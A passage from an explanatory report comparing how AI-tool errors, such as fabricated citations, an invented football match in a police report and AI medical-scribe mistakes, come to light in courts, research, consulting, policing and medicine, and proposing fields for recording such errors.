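Someone would also have to decide which sanctions are "AI-related", since in many rulings the judge only suspects AI. If clerks in one district counted these rulings and clerks in another didn't, the official figures would show a false difference between the districts.

A list of cases is also more useful than totals for some purposes. Pfefferkorn could correct Charlotin's data and work out the size of the law firms because she could read the orders behind the entries. Nobody could do that with a total such as "14 sanctions in the Southern District of New York", or match it against another list to estimate how many rulings are missing from both.

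Roberts hopes the figures will help show whether larger sanctions deter lawyers and whether judges' disclosure orders work. The figures could show where judges impose sanctions, but they couldn't answer either question without the number of AI-assisted filings. They would also leave out the judiciary's own errors, such as Judge Wingate's, for which the Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction.

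## What the court record teaches about reporting in other high-stakes uses

Five features of court cases make AI errors unusually easy to see. A brief cites authorities that anyone can look up, and the other side pays a lawyer to find faults in it. A named person signs the brief, which goes into a usually public file, and a judge may write a ruling about it. Researchers, consultants, police officers and doctors use similar AI tools, but their documents have only some of these features.

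| Feature | Research papers | Consulting reports | Police reports | Medical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim anyone can look up | References | References | A few facts | Almost none |
| Someone paid to find faults | No | No | A defence lawyer, if there is a prosecution | No |
| A named signer | The authors | Often just the firm | The officer | The clinician |
| A public file | Often | If the client publishes it | Rarely | No |
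| A written ruling | Occasionally a correction or retraction | No | Only if a court or inspector looks into it | Only after a complaint or lawsuit |

### Research papers

Research papers are the closest match to court filings. The main difference is that nobody has a strong motive to check a paper's references. Peer reviewers are mostly volunteers who concentrate on the argument, and no rival loses money over a fake citation.

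Yin estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent references in papers submitted to the preprint site arXiv passed its moderators. Among biology preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of such references remained in the journal version.

Outside auditors found these errors by running software over whole archives. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises a similar audit in The Lancet, which found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Some of these references may have come from paper mills, which sell fake studies, rather than from chatbots. The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers that reviewers had accepted.

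So it isn't enough for claims to be public and easy to check. Someone also needs a reason to check them.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's report came out on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. If a lawyer had put that quotation in a brief, it could have led to an entry in Charlotin's database.

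Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. He noticed more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times, and alerted journalists. Like Avianca's lawyers, he happened to know the field, but nobody was paying him to check the report.

A corrected version appeared on the department's website on 3 October, 91 days after the first. It removed more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), and disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newsday (2025) reported that Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee.

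Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations. Rudge disagreed, arguing in TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* that nobody could trust recommendations with such a basis. A judge facing a similar dispute over a brief could have examined the sources and explained in writing who was right. In this case, the public got a partial refund and the two opposing opinions, but no such explanation.

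### Police reports

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October a local safety group, advised by West Midlands Police, decided that Maccabi's fans should not attend. The police set out their evidence in a report for the group's next meeting, on 24 October. The report mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

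Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs about the error on 1 December. The JC (2025) reported that West Ham had played the Greek team Olympiacos on the date in question. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted the mistake but denied that the force had used AI. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of police, later wrote in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that another interviewee had blamed Microsoft Copilot. After weeks of denials, Guildford also acknowledged this in a letter to MPs, according to Gizmodo.

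Someone therefore flagged the false match within 38 days, but 82 days passed before the inspector reported that AI had probably produced it. By then he had interviewed 20 people and received about 200 documents, which is more attention than an ordinary burglary report would get.

AI probably contributed to the fan ban, but it's unclear how much, so public summaries of this case also need to be read with care. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the ban to the false report, but the safety group first decided on the ban eight days before the police produced that report. Cooke found that the police briefing on the day of the decision did not include the report's inaccuracies, though he thought they would still have influenced the officers who recommended the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi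 Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds that, according to confidential evidence, some key claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam also came from Copilot.

In routine police reports, often nobody can tell what the AI wrote. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, drafts reports from body camera audio. EFF, a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, found that the software discards its draft when the officer closes the window. If the final report contains a false statement, a defence lawyer has a strong motive to challenge it but can't establish whether the officer or the software wrote it.

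### Medical notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which the clinician checks and signs. The note is private, and no one is paid to find fault with it. Anyone else would need a recording of the consultation to check it.

Usually only the clinician can notice an AI scribe's error. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic whose scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Staff also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft for a patient who had described a history of cancer. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who used scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of their documents. If GPs correct these errors before signing, no one else sees them.

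In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes to find out what they get wrong. The consultations were recorded, acted or written for testing, so no real patients were involved. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and models from two companies then tried to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived in 177 notes (31%).

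Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. One named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, because the real name was inaudible. The scribes had no access to patient records, which probably made such errors more common. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 25%.

Two clinicians checked separate samples of the confirmed errors and agreed with 32 out of 33. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Either the models' standard was very strict, or the clinicians tended to accept whatever they were shown. The study measured only drafts, so the 31% is not the share of signed notes with errors.

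### Five lessons and the objections to them

#### Record the tool and its version

The tool field in Charlotin's database is mostly uninformative, and the West Midlands case shows why a brand name alone is not enough to work out what went wrong. The tool was known to be Copilot, but Microsoft could not reproduce the false football match, according to Gizmodo. Investigators would have had much better evidence if the police had saved the prompt, the output and the version of Copilot.

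Companies and their customers may prefer not to keep such records because lawyers can demand them. An Axon product manager said the company doesn't store original drafts because it doesn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for customers. That is a poor reason to discard drafts of police reports, since the original might help a defendant. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to keep the original AI draft and the footage or audio used to create it, according to Police1.

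Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of the three AI scribes they tested. A hospital that wants to record the version would have to require the vendor, by contract, to disclose it. Until then, recording the exact date and time would help, because the vendor could probably work out which version was running.

#### Record who caught the error and when

A record that lists only the error and the penalty doesn't show who caught the error, which a hospital needs to know to decide what to change. If pharmacists catch most serious errors in medical notes, the hospital should give them time and an easy way to report errors. If patients catch most of them, it should make the notes easier for patients to read.

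The main objection is privacy. In a village practice, an entry such as "the pharmacist, on 12 March" may identify both the person who reported the error and the patient. The practice could keep the full details and publish only a broad role and the number of days between signing and detection. Researchers would lose some information but could still compare different kinds of checkers.

#### Count corrected errors as well as punished ones

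Charlotin's database has to leave out errors that were quietly corrected. A similar record of errors by AI medical scribes would miss almost all of them, because clinicians are supposed to correct drafts before signing them. Those corrections are useful evidence about a scribe, even though the patient was not harmed.

But reporting every correction would add a lot of work for doctors, who use AI scribes partly to reduce paperwork. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 consultations at a large American hospital system over about 16 months. If 31% of the drafts had contained an error and each report had taken five minutes, doctors would have spent about 1,300 hours filing reports.

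A hospital could instead have someone check one note in 100 against the recording. In this example, that would be about 500 notes, enough to estimate a true error rate of 31% to within about four percentage points. It could then ask for individual reports only about errors that might have affected treatment. The checker should not be the doctor who signed the note, because that doctor may miss the same error twice. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* carried this risk, because clinicians audited themselves.

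#### Protect people who report promptly

West Midlands Police had not yet authorised its officers to use AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, so anyone who had used Copilot had a good reason to keep quiet about it. Guildford, the force's chief, later stepped down under pressure, Sky Sports reported. That may be fair, since he gave MPs false information, but it could also lead junior officers to hide their use of AI. Limited protection like that given to pilots would give them a reason to speak up early.

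Patients injured by a bad note might reasonably object that this protects careless doctors. The protection should therefore apply only to the report. The patient would still learn about the error and could use the note and the recording in a lawsuit. The hospital could still act against a doctor who kept signing notes without reading them.

Fear may not be the main reason people don't report. In Dai's study, 415 of the 470 doctors left no written feedback about their scribe, and one doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments. The study doesn't mention any punishment for leaving feedback. Some doctors may have seen no serious errors, and others may have corrected them without reporting them. Protecting people who report would probably help most with serious errors and unauthorised AI use, but people also need a quicker way to report everyday errors.

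#### Collect a denominator

AI-written documents are easy to count if the software labels them. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida adds a disclosure to each report written with Draft One, and a keyword search found more than 3,000 of them from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of such reports. Axon, which makes Draft One, tracks which reports use it and once exported the data for a Colorado police department, so the total needed to calculate a failure rate is sometimes missing only because the vendor hasn't shared it.

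But an error rate per document can look more precise than it is. Fox and colleagues found that between 28% and 97% of a sample of their notes contained an error, depending on how strictly reviewers judged them. The corrected audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* put the share of fabricated references at 0.14%, down from the withdrawn figure of 17%.

Automated checks also take more work than their price suggests. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a cost of a few cents per paper. But in Badalova and Mayr's test of five reference checkers, the one that found the most fakes caught 32 of 33 and wrongly flagged 36 of 71 good references, each of which someone has to look up.

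The same errors can also look rare or common, depending on whether a report counts them by sentence or by document. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes were hallucinated. If those errors were independent, about 31% of 25-sentence notes would contain at least one.

Publishing error rates could also penalize honest hospitals, because those that look harder for errors will report more of them. Comparisons should therefore use audits done the same way at every hospital, not the number of reports staff choose to file.

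### A one-page record for a clinical note

Suppose a woman sees her GP about chest pain. The doctor asks about allergies, but the recording doesn't pick up her answer, and the AI scribe writes that she is allergic to aspirin. Fox and colleagues found an error like this in their tests. Such an error is dangerous because doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks. The GP signs the note and refers her to a heart specialist. Nine days later a pharmacist asks her about the allergy and learns that she doesn't have it.

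The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry | Gap in the court data it would close |
|---|---|---|
| What the record covers | One error in one note, copied into one referral letter | An entry is one ruling, which may cover several filings |
| Tool and version | Scribe X, version 4.2, GP template | 80% of entries for US lawyers name no tool, and few of the rest give a version |
| Evidence of AI use | Software log and saved draft | Many entries rest on a judge's inference |
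| Drafted and signed | 3 March 2027, 10:14 and 10:21 | The database has no filing date |
| Checks before signing | GP read the note but did not replay the recording | Filers usually explain their checks only when they face punishment |
| The error and the source | Note: "allergic to aspirin"; recording: answer inaudible | The database counts errors but doesn't always list them |
| Type of error | Fabricated (other options: misrepresented, omitted, outdated) | The database has no category for omissions |
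| Who caught it and how | Pharmacist, by asking the patient | The database has no field for this |
| Date caught | 12 March, nine days after signing | Readers can't calculate a detection lag |
| Effect before correction | Specialist read the letter; treatment did not change | The database records penalties, not harm |
| Correction | Note corrected 12 March; specialist told 13 March | Quiet corrections often leave no ruling |
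| Disclosure and consequence | GP reported the error on 12 March; no penalty | The most successful admissions may never appear |
| Denominator | 1,840 AI-drafted notes in March; 92 audited, 27 with an error | Nobody knows the number of AI-assisted filings |

The scribe's software could fill in the version, the log, the times and the monthly total. The GP or the pharmacist would only need to describe the error, how it was discovered and what happened next. The patient's name and the full note would stay at the practice.

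The category for omissions matters because 23% of the scribes' confirmed errors in Fox's study were omissions, including diagnoses that the doctor had stated aloud. Someone who reads only the note is unlikely to notice them. The equivalent in court would be a brief that leaves out an important case that weakens the client's position, which could mislead a judge even if the brief contained no false citations.

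The row comparing the note with its source depends on someone keeping the recording. If the practice deletes it once the GP signs the note, investigators would have to rely on the doctor's and patient's memories. Keeping every recording forever would be a serious privacy risk, since patients discuss things they wouldn't want anyone else to hear. A reasonable compromise would be to delete recordings after a few months unless someone has reported an error, though this would lose the evidence for errors discovered later.

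### Failures with no simple check

In an article by Goodman, David Howorth, a director at the contract software company Avvoka, calls court hallucinations "the most obvious kind of AI error". He worries more about a plausible contract clause that is wrong for the deal. Alex Smith of the software company iManage adds that opponents tend to catch errors in court, while mistakes in contracts stay hidden until something goes wrong.

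The court record is a misleading sample of AI failures. Someone who had read only Charlotin's database might conclude that AI tools mostly fail by inventing sources. A hospital that took this view could buy software to catch invented drug names and fail to notice that its AI scribe regularly leaves out diagnoses.

Yin argues that errors like these are probably more common in clinical notes and government reports than in research papers, because those fields lack anything like a citation index. That seems plausible for errors that reach the final document, but poor checking doesn't make a tool produce more errors. Without audits, nobody knows how much worse those fields are.

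Misrepresented authority is an intermediate case, because reading the cited decision usually settles whether it supports the claim. Several errors in the West Midlands report were like this. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam, while Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal. Catching this error required talking to the Dutch police or reading their official reports closely, whereas a fixture list was enough to show that the West Ham match never took place.

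Medical notes contain similar errors, such as a planned heart test that the scribe records as already done. The recording can expose them, but reviewers may disagree about what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review the same suspected errors, it confirmed 9% under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. The record should therefore include the source passage, so that others can judge the error for themselves.

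A wrong diagnosis is much harder to record. The scribe may have written down everything correctly, and the diagnosis may have been reasonable given what the doctor knew. The mistake may become clear only months later, when another test finds the real illness. Even then, it's hard to tell whether the AI tool caused the mistake or the doctor would have made it anyway. To track these errors, hospitals would need to record the doctor's own view before the doctor sees the AI's advice, save that advice, and compare both with later test results.

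A biased decision may never look like an incident. Suppose an AI tool recommends urgent appointments for 30% of men and 20% of women with the same symptoms. Each woman's record could contain a sensible reason for making her wait, so neither she nor her doctor would have anything to report. The pattern would show up only if someone compared the recommendations for all the patients, including those nobody had complained about.
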